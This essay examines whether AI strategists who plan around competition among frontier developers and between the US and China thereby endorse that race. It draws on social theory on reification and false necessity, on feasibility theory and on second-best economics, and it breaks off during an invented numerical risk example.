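# When planning around AI competition becomes endorsing it

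## Predicting competition, planning around it and approving of it

The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete with one another, and officials in Washington increasingly describe AI as a contest with China. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe plan around this competition. These strategists, some of whom work for the developers, often assume that rivals will not stop. Critics, several of whom draw on social theory, reply that people created this competition and could end it, and that planners who treat it as inevitable help to sustain it.

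Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He therefore proposed denying those countries advanced chips for a few years and using the time gained to build more carefully, while still moving fast enough to beat them.

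A critic replied in Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* that this kind of thinking intensifies the competition. The critic cited the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself and others see a threat and arm in turn. The critic wrote that Amodei, by stressing hostility towards China over cooperation with it, was "creating the very danger he says he wishes to avoid".

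Both could be right. China's leaders might have carried on whatever any American wrote, and American plans to outrun them might still give them one more reason to hurry. The critic offered no evidence about how Chinese officials read such plans. Amodei thought they would refuse a deal because the technology was enormously valuable and there was no way to enforce one. The two are also partly arguing about different statements.

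### Three statements

A bakery owner who says that the market sets wages may be making three separate claims, and each has a counterpart in planning about AI.

| | About AI | About the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Rivals will keep racing. | Other bakeries will go on paying $15 an hour. |
| Constraint | Our plan takes that as given. | Our budget takes $15 as the going rate. |
| Justification | So we may race too. | So we do nothing wrong by paying $15. |

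Suppose the prediction about the other bakeries is true. The owner might still be able to pay $16 and lose fewer staff, or might support a higher minimum wage for every bakery in town. The owner has to take competitors' wages into account, but they don't show that the owner's own wages can't rise. Now suppose the constraint holds as well, because margins are so thin that paying another dollar an hour would close the shop. The owner then has a good reason not to pay more, but that reason doesn't make $15 fair or justify lobbying against the higher minimum wage.

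With AI too, a person can predict a race without planning around it or approving of it. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rightly describes that race as "predicted, not endorsed".

A person can also take the prediction seriously without treating it as a constraint on their plans. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to signal seriousness to China, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to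 race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland allows for the outcome Amodei predicted in January, but wants to find out through talks whether the prediction is right before acting on it.

Much therefore depends on whether a strategist has a hard or a soft planning constraint in mind. A hard constraint rules an option out, while a soft one makes it difficult or unlikely and can change. "Fundamentally untenable" implies a hard constraint, but the reasons Amodei gave for it (money, military value, no enforcement) describe a soft one, because governments could in principle build the means of enforcement that he found missing.

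A developer that expects others to race needs a further premise to justify racing itself: it has to show that its participation leaves the world safer than its absence would. In a comment on a forum post about *When AI Builds Itself*, a publication of the Anthropic Institute, one reader argued that racing towards AI that improves itself, without first making it safe, would kill everyone, and that a company cannot excuse this by pointing to other "bad actors". If the commenter is right about the danger, the existence of reckless rivals does not excuse a company for racing.

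Amodei (2026) supplies such a premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company draws its competitors towards better practice. Amodei reported that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. The justification depends on this effect being large enough, rather than on the prediction about rivals alone. Whether it is large enough is an empirical question that is hard to answer, because nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without Anthropic.

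### Four senses of endorsement

When critics accuse strategists of endorsing competition, they may mean any of four things.

Approving of competition is the easiest of the three to recognize. Senator Ted Cruz said, when he announced a 2025 Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the remark as a typical case of race rhetoric used against regulation. The American government's AI Action Plan also has "Winning the Race" in its title. People who talk like this want the race to happen, or at least want to win it more than they want it to end.

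A person may instead excuse conduct by citing competition as a reason an ordinary rule should not apply. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI has argued against some regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt American prospects against China. Someone can make that argument and still regret the race.

People can also endorse competition by no longer looking for alternatives to it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained that Amodei's January essay did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Mowshowitz added that the silence might reflect limits on what a chief executive can say, so the omission is weak evidence of what Amodei believed. Even so, the essay presented readers with a choice between racing carefully and losing. In Astral Codex Ten's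 satire *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing to negotiate a pause on both sides, and an opponent keeps replying as if the supporter wanted America to stop alone. The satire isn't evidence of how common this habit is, but it illustrates how an option can drop out of a discussion without anyone having refuted it.

The last sense is acting in a way that sustains competition, whatever one thinks of it. Amodei came close to conceding this in November, writing that the Race to the Top works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Two days after the essay appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responded to this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race as well, both towards better safety practice and towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mowshowitz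 did not deny that the pull towards better practice is real, but objected that the "top" Anthropic has in mind remains far too low to be worth the extra speed.

A strategist can dislike competition intensely and still endorse it in either of these last two ways. In his January essay, for example, Amodei plainly took no pleasure in the situation. He wrote that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it, and he called this predicament "the trap". Yet a person who has concluded that there is no way out of the competition has little reason to keep looking for one.

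By November Amodei was asking for legislation to govern the pace of AI, so he was still looking for some kinds of alternative. But he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" describes a constraint, while "undesirable" expresses a preference. Someone who believes both has less motive to check whether stopping or pausing is really infeasible than someone who would be glad to learn that it was feasible.

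For this reason, the argument over sincerity, which takes up much of the public debate, settles less than the people in it suppose. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine. If it was genuine, Anthropic's leaders do not approve of the race, but their plans might still overlook ways to end it, and their releases might still speed it up.

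### Who is arguing, and about what problem

In September 2026, the disagreement extended to the developers' own staff. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) collected statements from a single week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, and said he believed the company was trying its best. Hubinger and Coxon might both be correct, since a company can try its best within a race and still help cause it.

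Those outside the companies include strategists such as Lifland and officials such as Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said that week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Among the critics, Mowshowitz shares most of the strategists' fears about AI but disagrees with their methods. The Current Affairs critic doubts the picture of democracies competing against autocracies and blames capitalism and nationalism for the haste.

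These positions rest on different beliefs about what AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into a "dominance doctrine", in which the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else; an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity probably loses control of superintelligence whoever builds it; and a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much human work without upending the world order. People who believe the dominance doctrine see staying ahead as an imperative, while those who believe the extinction doctrine think there is nothing to win. Many experts, including Amodei, hedge between these two doctrines and so are drawn to both conclusions.

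Silicon Valley was accused of mistaking the market for nature before any of these companies existed. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Barbrook and Cameron accused its enthusiasts of believing that governments which meddle with markets and technology defy "the primary laws of nature", and reported that the executive editor of *Wired* equated the market's invisible hand with Darwinian evolution. Critics now call this naturalization, which means presenting a social arrangement as if no one could alter it. (Social theorists have more exact terms for related errors, including reification and false necessity.) Amodei left himself open to the charge in January when he said that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the moment humanity invented the transistor. The charge fits his proposals for export controls and common legal rules much less well, because they assume that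 governments can change how companies and countries compete.

Most of the strategists would say that they are describing a collective action problem, not a law of nature. In a collective action problem, everyone in a group would do better if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Fishing crews that share a shrinking stock face this problem, because any crew that stays in port gives up its catch and hardly helps the fish. A frontier developer that holds back alone might lose customers, investors or influence over how the technology turns out. The competitive pressure on a developer or a state is the loss it expects from moving more slowly than its rivals.

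Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing down would likely be a good thing, but that without a global means of coordination, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under pressure from their rivals. The passage appears in Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the argument, a pause by one developer alone would only change who leads. A coordinated slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

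If that diagnosis is correct, it supports less than strategists sometimes conclude from it. Even if no member of a group can stop alone, the members may be able to stop together, as fishing crews have often done by agreeing on quotas. The diagnosis also gives a developer reason to act, for example by supporting rules that would bind its competitors too. How a developer responds to such rules is better evidence of whether it approves of the competition than any statement of regret. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of warning in public while their lobbyists did the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, but this did not address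 Bores's complaint about obstruction.

### Four checks

Strategists argue, with some force, that a plan has to start from what its makers can bring about. Taking competition into account is not in itself a fault. Anyone writing or judging such a plan can use four checks to tell whether its makers are describing competition or endorsing it.

1. Is the constraint stated so that it could prove false? "The Chinese won't pause" passes, because an American government could make an offer and see. The Center for American Progress urged Washington to do roughly that when talks with Beijing were in prospect in September 2026. "Inevitable since the transistor" fails, since no event could count against it. Even the word "race" deserves a test: Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that it flattens the two countries' quite different aims.

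2. Does the planner count its own conduct as fixed? A developer who forecasts that "the industry" will not slow down is forecasting its own behaviour along with everyone else's. The bakery owner does the same, whose $15 is part of the going rate.

3. Do the payoffs, meaning what each side stands to gain or lose from each course, support the conclusion? People may race hard for a prize that racing cannot win. A writer at AI Impacts, a research group, compares them to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play is real enough, but it reveals nothing about what the event rewards.

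4. Does the assumption help to bring about what it predicts? Grace Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a loop in which American talk of a winner-take-all contest gives China's leaders reason to speed up, and their speeding up then makes the American talk look justified. If the loop is strong, a forecast of racing can come true partly because planners acted on it. If it is weak, China would have raced anyway, and the strategist has merely been accurate.

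## Reification and false necessity in social theory

Long before anyone competed to build AI, social theorists accused economists, lawyers and officials of mistaking human arrangements for facts of nature. Their accusations differ over what the mistake is and who could correct it. These differences matter to a strategist who has to answer the accusation, because in some versions a person inside a competition may still be right to feel trapped by it.

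### Calculating within a system

The oldest version is Karl Marx's account of commodity fetishism, which Osborne, in *Commodity*, calls probably the best known of Marx's critical ideas about capitalism. In *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that a commodity, meaning anything people make for sale, looks trivial at first but on closer analysis is "a very queer thing". A farmer, a miller and a baker depend on one another's work, but in a market they may never meet, and the baker just notices that the price of flour has risen. Their dealings with one another look to them like dealings between wheat, flour and bread, and the price seems to belong to the flour as its weight does. Even a baker who understands the theory must still pay the new price. Marx thought fetishism was inseparable from producing goods for sale, so better education would not cure it.

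The Hungarian Marxist philosopher Lukacs extended the idea from goods to the whole of modern life in *History & Class Consciousness* (1923). For him, reification occurs when "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing" and so seems to follow its own laws. People discover these laws and can use them to their advantage, but each finds that nothing they do alters the process. Workers come to regard even their ability to work as a thing they own and sell.

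According to Lukacs, people then calculate where the "ready-made" laws will probably lead and take precautions against accidents, very often without trying to intervene. He gave insurance as an example. A fire insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year and set its premiums to match, without asking whether a different way of building would prevent the fires. Lukacs saw the same passivity in people who looked much more active. In his view, a worker minding a machine, an entrepreneur facing a new type of machinery and a technologist judging whether a piece of science will be profitable differed only in degree.

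A frontier developer that predicts its rivals' next releases and sets its own schedule to match fits this description well. But people can calculate and intervene at the same time. American fire insurers made many forecasts, and in 1905 their trade association also published a model building code for cities to adopt. A critic who accuses a strategist of reification therefore has to show that forecasting has replaced attempts to change what the forecasts describe.

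Lukacs gave competition a special part in his account, quoting Marx's remark that it makes each capitalist feel the inner laws of capitalist production as "external coercive laws". An owner who stops enlarging the factory falls behind owners who continue, so the pressure to grow feels like an outside force, although it consists of other owners enlarging their factories for the same reason. Today's strategists describe competitive pressure in almost the same way.

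In a note to his essay on reification, Lukacs wrote that the system's appearance of independence is "fully justified" from the standpoint of the individual. In the essay's last part, he went further, calling reification "irremovable" for the individual and saying that only a class can change society as a whole. On this view, a single company that says "we cannot stop" may be right, and is mistaken only if it concludes that nobody can. Lukacs meant the industrial working class, which he expected to act once it understood its position, but the revolutions he hoped for in Western Europe never succeeded. He could not say how anyone might judge beforehand whether that class would act.

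He also noticed that a belief about what exists can become a belief about what is right. The German jurist Hugo defended slavery as lawful on the grounds that the law had allowed it for millennia and that millions of educated people had accepted it. Hugo's argument has the same form as the bakery owner's inference from "everyone pays $15" to "there is nothing wrong with $15".

### Facts that people keep producing

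In a 1967 preface, Lukacs regretted having treated everything people produce that takes on an existence of its own as a form of alienation, when some of it, such as language, is simply part of living together. *The Social Construction of Reality* (Berger and Luckmann, 1966) had already made this distinction.

Berger and Luckmann observed that people face institutions as undeniable facts, whether they like them or not. A tenant who thinks of rent as a mere convention will still face eviction for not paying it, and is right to plan around the due date. Reification is the further step of perceiving the products of human activity "as if they were something else than human products", for example as facts of nature, cosmic laws or the will of God. For Berger and Luckmann, the decisive question is whether someone facing an institution still knows that people made it and can therefore remake it.

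People can reify an institution even while they are producing it. A married couple may believe that marriage follows from biology or divine command, yet marriage exists only because couples like them keep marrying and living as spouses. People can also reify their own roles. According to Berger and Luckmann, they typically do this by saying that they have no choice but to act as they do because of their position, whether as a father, a general or the chairman of a board. A chief executive who says that anyone in charge of an AI company would have to keep up with the others is making the same claim. The job may really require this, but it does so partly because the people who hold it keep doing it.

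None of this gives one person's insight much power. In *Society as a Human Product*, an extract from their book, Berger and Luckmann (1966) reject the "Promethean vision of the solitary individual" and insist that people make their society together. Berger also wrote that institutions one person dreams up, however superior, remain "phantasmata" until other people recognize them. Berger and Luckmann did think that some circumstances, such as contact with a different society or life on the margins of one's own, help people see their institutions as human products. If so, a planner inside a frontier developer is badly placed to judge which of its constraints are fixed, and would do well to ask outsiders.

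### Unger's theory, step by step

In *False Necessity* (2004, first published in 1987), Roberto Unger, a Brazilian legal scholar at Harvard, tried to explain why institutions last "without denying their contingency", the fact that they might have been different. He wanted to do more than remind people who had made their institutions.

Unger began by separating a society's routines from what he called its formative context. Routines are the things people bargain and fight over in ordinary years, such as budgets, elections and pay. The formative context is the set of institutions and assumptions that shapes those fights. In the rich democracies of the time, according to the historian Perry Anderson's *Roberto Unger and the Politics of Empowerment* (1989), it included constitutions that divided power and markets based on absolute property rights. Anderson also retells Unger's example of a routine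 that leaves its context unchanged. Reformers guide investment and redistribute income, struggles over wages push up prices, businesses lose confidence, and a government restores market discipline until the next reformers arrive. The parties fight fiercely, but they don't change the property rights that keep the cycle going.

Unger then attacked two groups of social scientists, one of which looks for laws of history. Zhiyuan Cui, in an *Introduction* to Unger's writings, explains that these theorists, with Marx as the main example, distinguish context from routine but add two mistaken beliefs. They hold that each context belongs to a type, such as capitalism, that is an indivisible package, and that deep laws limit the possible types or fix the order in which they appear.

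Unger replied that the packages are accidents. Liberal constitutions were designed in the eighteenth century, and nobody designed them for the mass parties that emerged in the nineteenth. Large corporations became dominant later, after hard-fought contests, and the assembly line came later still. Because no inner logic binds the parts together, people can replace one without waiting to replace the rest.

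The other group is ordinary social scientists, who have no theory of history. They study how people vote, bargain and compromise under existing institutions, and they can predict well while ignoring those institutions, as long as the institutions are stable. Cui reports that Unger thought they came to see society as a "resigned insider" would. Goldstein (1989), in *The Limits of Politics*, quotes Unger's complaint that both groups take the existing framework for granted and so lend it "a semblance of necessity and authority".

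The complaint about ordinary social science applies more to AI strategy than the attack on laws of history does, because few strategists believe in such laws. A strategist may still rely on a model in which computing power and capability grow while the number of developers, their owners and their legal duties stay constant. Such a model might forecast well for years. It doesn't imply that the constants can't change, but people who use it every day and never see them change can easily come to believe they can't.

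One form of the error, which Unger called institutional fetishism, is to equate an abstract idea such as democracy or the market economy with the particular institutions a country happens to have. He argued that Western property law is one possible way to organize a market and that political struggles shaped its details. Goldstein gives the example of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which Canada added to its constitution in 1982. The legal scholar R. A. Macdonald remarked that it was as if the Charter completed an "inevitable progression" that had begun with custom. Goldstein thinks Canadians debated the alternatives so narrowly partly because the Charter seemed natural. In AI, the equivalent would be to speak of "developing AI" as if the phrase could only mean a few companies, under pressure from investors, building ever more general systems.

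Unger held that formative contexts differ in how open they are to revision, and he called the denial of this "structure fetishism". Cui illustrates the difference with a series running from hereditary castes through feudal estates and modern social classes to future "parties of opinion", each less rigid than the one before. Unger measured openness by how far people would have to depart from their ordinary activities to change the framework. A country where voters can change the electoral system by referendum is more open in this sense than one where they would need a revolution. A strategist who cannot end a race may still be able to make it easier to change, for instance by setting up regular talks or means of inspection before anyone agrees to slow down. Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei's January essay ignored the capacity to slow down later was in effect about openness.

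### Rivalry between states

Robert Cox, a scholar of international relations, applied similar reasoning to states in *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981). He distinguished problem-solving theory, which takes the existing order as given and aims to make it work smoothly, from critical theory, which examines how the order came about and whether it may be changing. A US official working out how many advanced chips to let China buy is solving a problem in Cox's sense, while someone who asks how the American and Chinese governments came to treat AI as a contest is doing critical theory.

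Cox granted that analysts who hold most of the world constant can examine the rest more precisely than critical theorists can. He objected that people forget they are holding it constant, and that their advice then tends to favour those who are comfortable with the existing order. He also required critical theorists to consider only alternatives that the existing world could feasibly develop into, and to reject improbable ones as firmly as they reject the idea that the present order is permanent. Critics of AI strategy who invoke Cox take on the same obligation.

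Alexander Wendt's *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) argues that the absence of a world government does not by itself explain why states become rivals, because it does not determine whom a state fears. Many theorists had reasoned that without a world government to protect them, states must look after themselves and compete for power. Yet Americans in the Cold War worried about Soviet missiles and hardly at all about British ones, although both could have destroyed American cities.

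The difference, in Wendt's account, comes from what states have learned to expect of each other. Two states that meet for the first time have no reason to assume the worst. One makes a move, perhaps an ambiguous one. The other interprets it and responds, and the first then interprets the response. After enough rounds, each has a settled view of the other. If the rounds went badly, each arms against an enemy that the exchange helped create. Wendt thought states could sometimes reverse the process, and pointed to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt in the late 1980s, when he took conciliatory steps without waiting for the United States to do the same.

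But Wendt also wrote that once states expect rivalry, each faces that expectation as an objective social fact, and those that compete do better than those that trust. One predatory state may be enough to force the rest to arm. Wendt's theory therefore doesn't refute Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause, but it suggests asking which past moves, on both sides, led officials to believe this and what move might change their minds.

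### From "people made it" to "people can change it"

Much of this work starts from the premise that people made an institution and moves towards the conclusion that people can change it. These may not be the same people.

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left. Every driver helped to keep the practice going, though no law of nature required it. A driver who reasoned that the rule was only a convention and moved to the other side would have caused a crash. Parliament, however, could change the rule for everyone. It voted to do so in 1963, and after four years of preparation, which included converting or replacing buses whose doors would have opened onto the traffic, the whole country switched on one September morning. Whether Swedes could change the rule depended on who was acting, how much time they had and how much they were willing to spend.

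Social phenomena are also not always easier to change than natural ones. Glasses correct short sight, which has natural causes, while a blood feud consists entirely of human conduct and can continue after everyone who remembers how it began has died.

In *False contingency*, Marks (2009) reversed Unger's phrase "false necessity" to name the opposite error. Marks, an international lawyer, agrees that people made history and can remake it, but worries that scholars who keep saying so neglect an equally important point, that "possibilities are framed by circumstances" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2022, *Contingency*). Anyone who thinks a frontier developer could simply stop because no law of physics forces it to continue has neglected that point.

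The philosopher Ian Hacking analyzed arguments of this kind in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). He found that people who call something a social construction usually start from a situation in which others take it for granted. They then make one or more of three claims: that it need not have existed, that it is bad as it is, and that we would be much better off without it. Each claim needs its own evidence. None of them establishes that anyone can remove the thing, so the last row below adds that as a fourth claim.

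| Claim | What a critic needs to show | In the case of the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| It need not have existed. | A point at which events could have gone another way | Founders, investors or governments had other realistic choices. |
| It is bad as it is. | Harm that outweighs any good it does | Haste costs more in safety than the public gains from faster progress. |
| We would be much better off without it. | A comparison with what would replace it | The replacement, perhaps a treaty or perhaps one dominant developer, would be safer. |
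| We can get rid of it. | Someone able to act, a way to do it and a bearable cost | Particular governments or companies could slow down together and check on one another. |

Many strategists already accept the first claim, that people created the race, since they describe it as a collective action problem among companies and governments. Anthropic, which said in June that slowing down would likely be a good thing, comes close to accepting the next two as well. Hacking used the word "ironic" for the attitude of someone who sees that a thing is a product of history but cannot, for now, avoid treating it as part of the world. A strategist who regrets the race and plans around it may hold this attitude without making a logical error. Such a strategist disputes the claim in the last row.

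Critics sometimes add that belief in an unstoppable race suits the people who profit from it. The best-known version of the general idea is Cox's claim that theory is "always for someone and for some purpose". Hacking, following the sociologist Karl Mannheim, called this kind of argument unmasking and distinguished it from refutation, because showing what purpose an idea serves does not settle whether it is true. Frontier developers may benefit when officials believe that a pause would hand the lead to China. Whether it would do so depends on Chinese laboratories, their supply of chips and their government's intentions, and the developers' profits are not evidence about any of those. The developers' interest does give officials a good reason to get a second opinion.

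### Anderson and Galston against Unger

Anderson admired Unger's programme, which he said had no contemporary counterpart for "sheer imaginative attack", but he found the idea of a formative context too vague. Unger never specified which resources and institutions belong to it, or which of them the others depend on. A planner who accepts that the context has separable parts therefore still does not know which one to work on.

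Anderson also questioned Unger's history. Unger argued that small, flexible producers could have built a modern economy in place of mass-production industry, and that they lost for political reasons, because they threatened traditional elites more than big business did. Anderson asked why, then, small producers did not win in North America, where such elites were relatively absent. Critics who say that AI might have developed along a gentler path face the same kind of question, and would need a comparable case in which the supposed obstacle was missing.

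A deeper puzzle for Anderson was why the rich democracies have turned out so alike if history is so full of accident. Unger suggested that they faced similar problems and that leading states pressed latecomers to imitate them. Anderson thought this lame, but the point about imitation deserves more credit, even though it does little for Unger's cause. When states copy the leader because they fear falling behind, competition can spread an accidental arrangement around the world without any law of history. Any one country will then find the arrangement very hard to abandon. An AI race could likewise be accidental and yet very hard for any one country to leave.

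Anderson's most practical objection was that Unger left it unclear who would carry out the transformation or resist it, skirted the turmoil that might follow, and wrote as if the scheme had "no losers". Any plan to slow AI has potential losers, including shareholders, employees who hold stock, and officials who think their country's safety depends on its lead in AI. A critic who proposes a slowdown without saying how to defeat, persuade or compensate them repeats Unger's omission.

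William Galston, a political theorist, sympathized with Unger's attempt to describe a good society in full but thought Unger was inconsistent about what is possible. *False Universality* distinguishes several meanings of "possible". Something can be logically and physically possible but unachievable in practice. For example, nobody could have persuaded the Congress of the time to cut the defence budget by ninety per cent. Galston places serious politics in the gap between what the laws of nature allow and what people can currently bring about. He complains that Unger rejects some social schemes as unstable because they ignore how people behave, while denying that any standard of possibility holds across all contexts.

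Galston thinks society is neither natural nor purely an artifact, because people form communities partly for survival and security, and those aims limit which institutions will work. For the same reason, a strategist has to take a government's fear of a rival's weapons seriously, even if that government did much to create the rivalry.

Galston also objected to the value Unger placed on keeping everything open. Unger had written that the growth of ennobling passions seems to depend on losing one's settled place in the world, and Galston asked whether unemployment ennobles steelworkers. He argued that most people want a settled life and would dread a world that a few visionaries had rebuilt to suit themselves. Some fixed structures also give people freedom, as the sonnet and the blues have done for poets and musicians. This is a problem for critics of the AI race who borrow from Unger, because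 an agreement to slow down would have to be a fixed structure too. If any party could revise it in a week, the others would have little reason to hold back.

Unger has answers to some of these objections. Cui stresses that Unger recognizes the "resilience and power" of formative contexts and denies only that any higher necessity stands behind them, so it is unfair to read Unger as claiming that people can change whatever they can imagine changing. His programme would guarantee every citizen a minimum income, which would give the steelworkers some protection. Goldstein also quotes Unger's admission that the project is "morally perilous".

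A treaty can be open to revision without being weak, because members can still rely on it if it binds them between scheduled reviews. Unger could also say that reformers can begin without a theory of total transformation, because contexts can be changed piece by piece. That reply weakens Anderson's complaint about missing opponents but does not fully answer it, since each piece has its own defenders.

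### What keeps the constraint in place?

These objections make it hard to share Unger's confidence that petty disputes could escalate at any moment into a struggle over the structure of society. His method of taking a constraint apart holds up better, as does Berger and Luckmann's distinction between respecting an institution as a fact and forgetting who produces it. Anyone writing or judging a plan can combine the two by asking which people, rules and habits keep a constraint in place, and whether the planners know that they do.

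A company's planners might assume that it would lose its lead within months if it slowed down. That assumption rests partly on people: investors who would move their money, engineers who would join a rival, and customers who would switch. It also rests on rules, including competition law, which limits what rivals may agree among themselves, and on the lack of any law that would slow all of them at once. It rests on habits too, such as judging a company by how its newest model ranks against the others. One part may not be social, because others can copy a method once it is public, although companies decide whether to publish.

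The planners can then ask, as the Swedes had to, who could change each item, by when, and what they would have to give up. If nothing on the list will change in time, the planners have good grounds for treating the constraint as fixed for now, and a critic who still accuses them of reification should have to name the item they misjudged. Planners who can name only "the market" or "China" cannot yet make that case, because they cannot say what would have to change for the constraint to lift. The list should also include their own company's releases if these help keep its rivals hurrying.

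## The case for planning within what is feasible

Even after planners trace a constraint to the people, rules and habits behind it, they have to decide what to do while those stay as they are. Strategists hold that a responsible plan assigns each step to someone who can take it early enough to matter, and that planners should compare the likely result with what would happen without the plan. A description of how the world ought to handle AI may supply the goal, but a safety team with eighteen months and no influence in Beijing also needs work it can do itself.

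This standard matters morally as well as practically, because when a plan fails, the people who wrote it are rarely the only ones who suffer. If a careful company gives up its position hoping others will follow, and they don't, everyone has to live with whatever the others build.

### Feasible for whom, and by when

Politicians often call proposals infeasible, but philosophers had seldom examined feasibility in its own right before Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith published *Political Feasibility* in 2012. Roughly, they call a state of affairs feasible if we could actually bring it about. Feasibility in their sense is always relative to particular agents in particular historical circumstances.

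They proposed two tests. The categorical test is whether a hard constraint rules the outcome out. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019), which restates and defends their account, lists the hard constraints as the limits set by logic, concepts, metaphysics and the laws of nature. For example, nobody alive can prevent the Second World War, because nobody can travel back in time. The comparative test is how likely an outcome is if someone acts to bring it about. Soft constraints affect that likelihood, and they include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motivation. A person's own reluctance does not count as a constraint on that person.

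By these definitions, hardly anything that strategists call impossible is impossible. Chinese leaders' refusal to pause, the prospect of investors selling their shares, and the lack of inspectors are all soft constraints. Strategists can more defensibly use the comparative test and claim that attempting a slowdown is less likely to succeed than attempting something else.

The comparative test is also easy to confuse with a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a treaty between the United States and China a 5% chance. The forecaster may think the talks would probably fail, or that no American president will open them. Only the first makes a treaty infeasible for the American government. For a researcher with no say in American policy, both are obstacles, because the reluctance is the president's and not the researcher's own.

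Feasibility also changes over time. Two governments that cannot verify a pause this year might be able to in three years if their engineers start now. Strategists who call something infeasible should therefore specify the period they mean, and can include work to ease the constraint in their plan.

The political theorist David Wiens doubts that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is sound. As Silva reports the objection, the world has a limited stock of money, technology, institutions and motivation, and people have limited ways to increase it. So people may be unable to achieve two goals together even if they could achieve either one alone. Silva replies that the relevant stock is the one available to each agent. American volunteers with day jobs may have to choose between campaigning for electoral reform and for better health care, but members of Congress and the president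 could change the health system by passing a bill.

Wiens and Silva both make a point that strategists can use. A safety group with twenty staff may be right to give up on a treaty and spend its time on something it can finish. But the group would be wrong to tell a government that a treaty is therefore infeasible.

### The theory of the second best

Strategists can also draw on a 1956 result in economics by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Sometimes an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, for instance because a monopolist charges more for its product than an extra unit costs to make. According to the encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best*, Lipsey and Lancaster showed that it is then generally no longer best to meet the other conditions, even where people could.

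Suppose a town has one cement plant, which keeps its price high by producing little. Ideally, the plant would face competition and pay for the dust it emits. If nobody can make it pay for the dust, a second plant will bring cheaper cement and more dust, and the town may end up worse off. Competition is part of the best arrangement, but it can do harm without a charge for dust.

Many strategists argue similarly that a careful developer that pauses alone would only hand its lead to a careless one. Even if all developers ought to slow down together, it doesn't follow that any one of them ought to do so alone.

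The theory doesn't show that the careful developer should race, however. It established only that the effect of any one policy change on a community's welfare varies with the context, according to Lipsey (2012) in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*. He was criticizing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had argued that governments that cannot reach the full optimum should, in quite general circumstances, still meet the ideal conditions piecemeal. Lipsey's point counts equally against a general rule of staying in the race, so someone has to estimate what a pause would do in each case.

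### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Two developers, one careful and one careless, compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and only the leader's system can cause a catastrophe. If the careful developer leads, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If the careless one leads, it is 15%. While both race, the careful developer has a 60% chance of leading, so the total risk is

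0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%.

If the careful developer pauses, its chance of leading falls to 10%, and the total risk is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15% = 14%.

So far, the pause raises the risk by five percentage points, from 9% to 14%. But a pause by a leading company might also alarm legislators into passing rules that cut the risk to 3%, whichever company leads. If the probability of this is r, the risk after a pause is 3r + 14(1 − r), or (14 − 11r)%. The pause therefore lowers the risk only if r exceeds 5/11, about 45%.

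The 5 in that fraction is the added risk from a pause that prompts no rules, calculated by multiplying the careful developer's lost chance of leading (50 percentage points) by the difference in risk between the two developers (10 points). The 11 is how many points the rules would take off the risk, from 14% to 3%. People who disagree about pausing can work out which of these inputs they disagree about, and changing just one can change the answer a lot.

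| What changes | Risk if it races | Risk if it pauses and no rules follow | Pausing wins if r exceeds |
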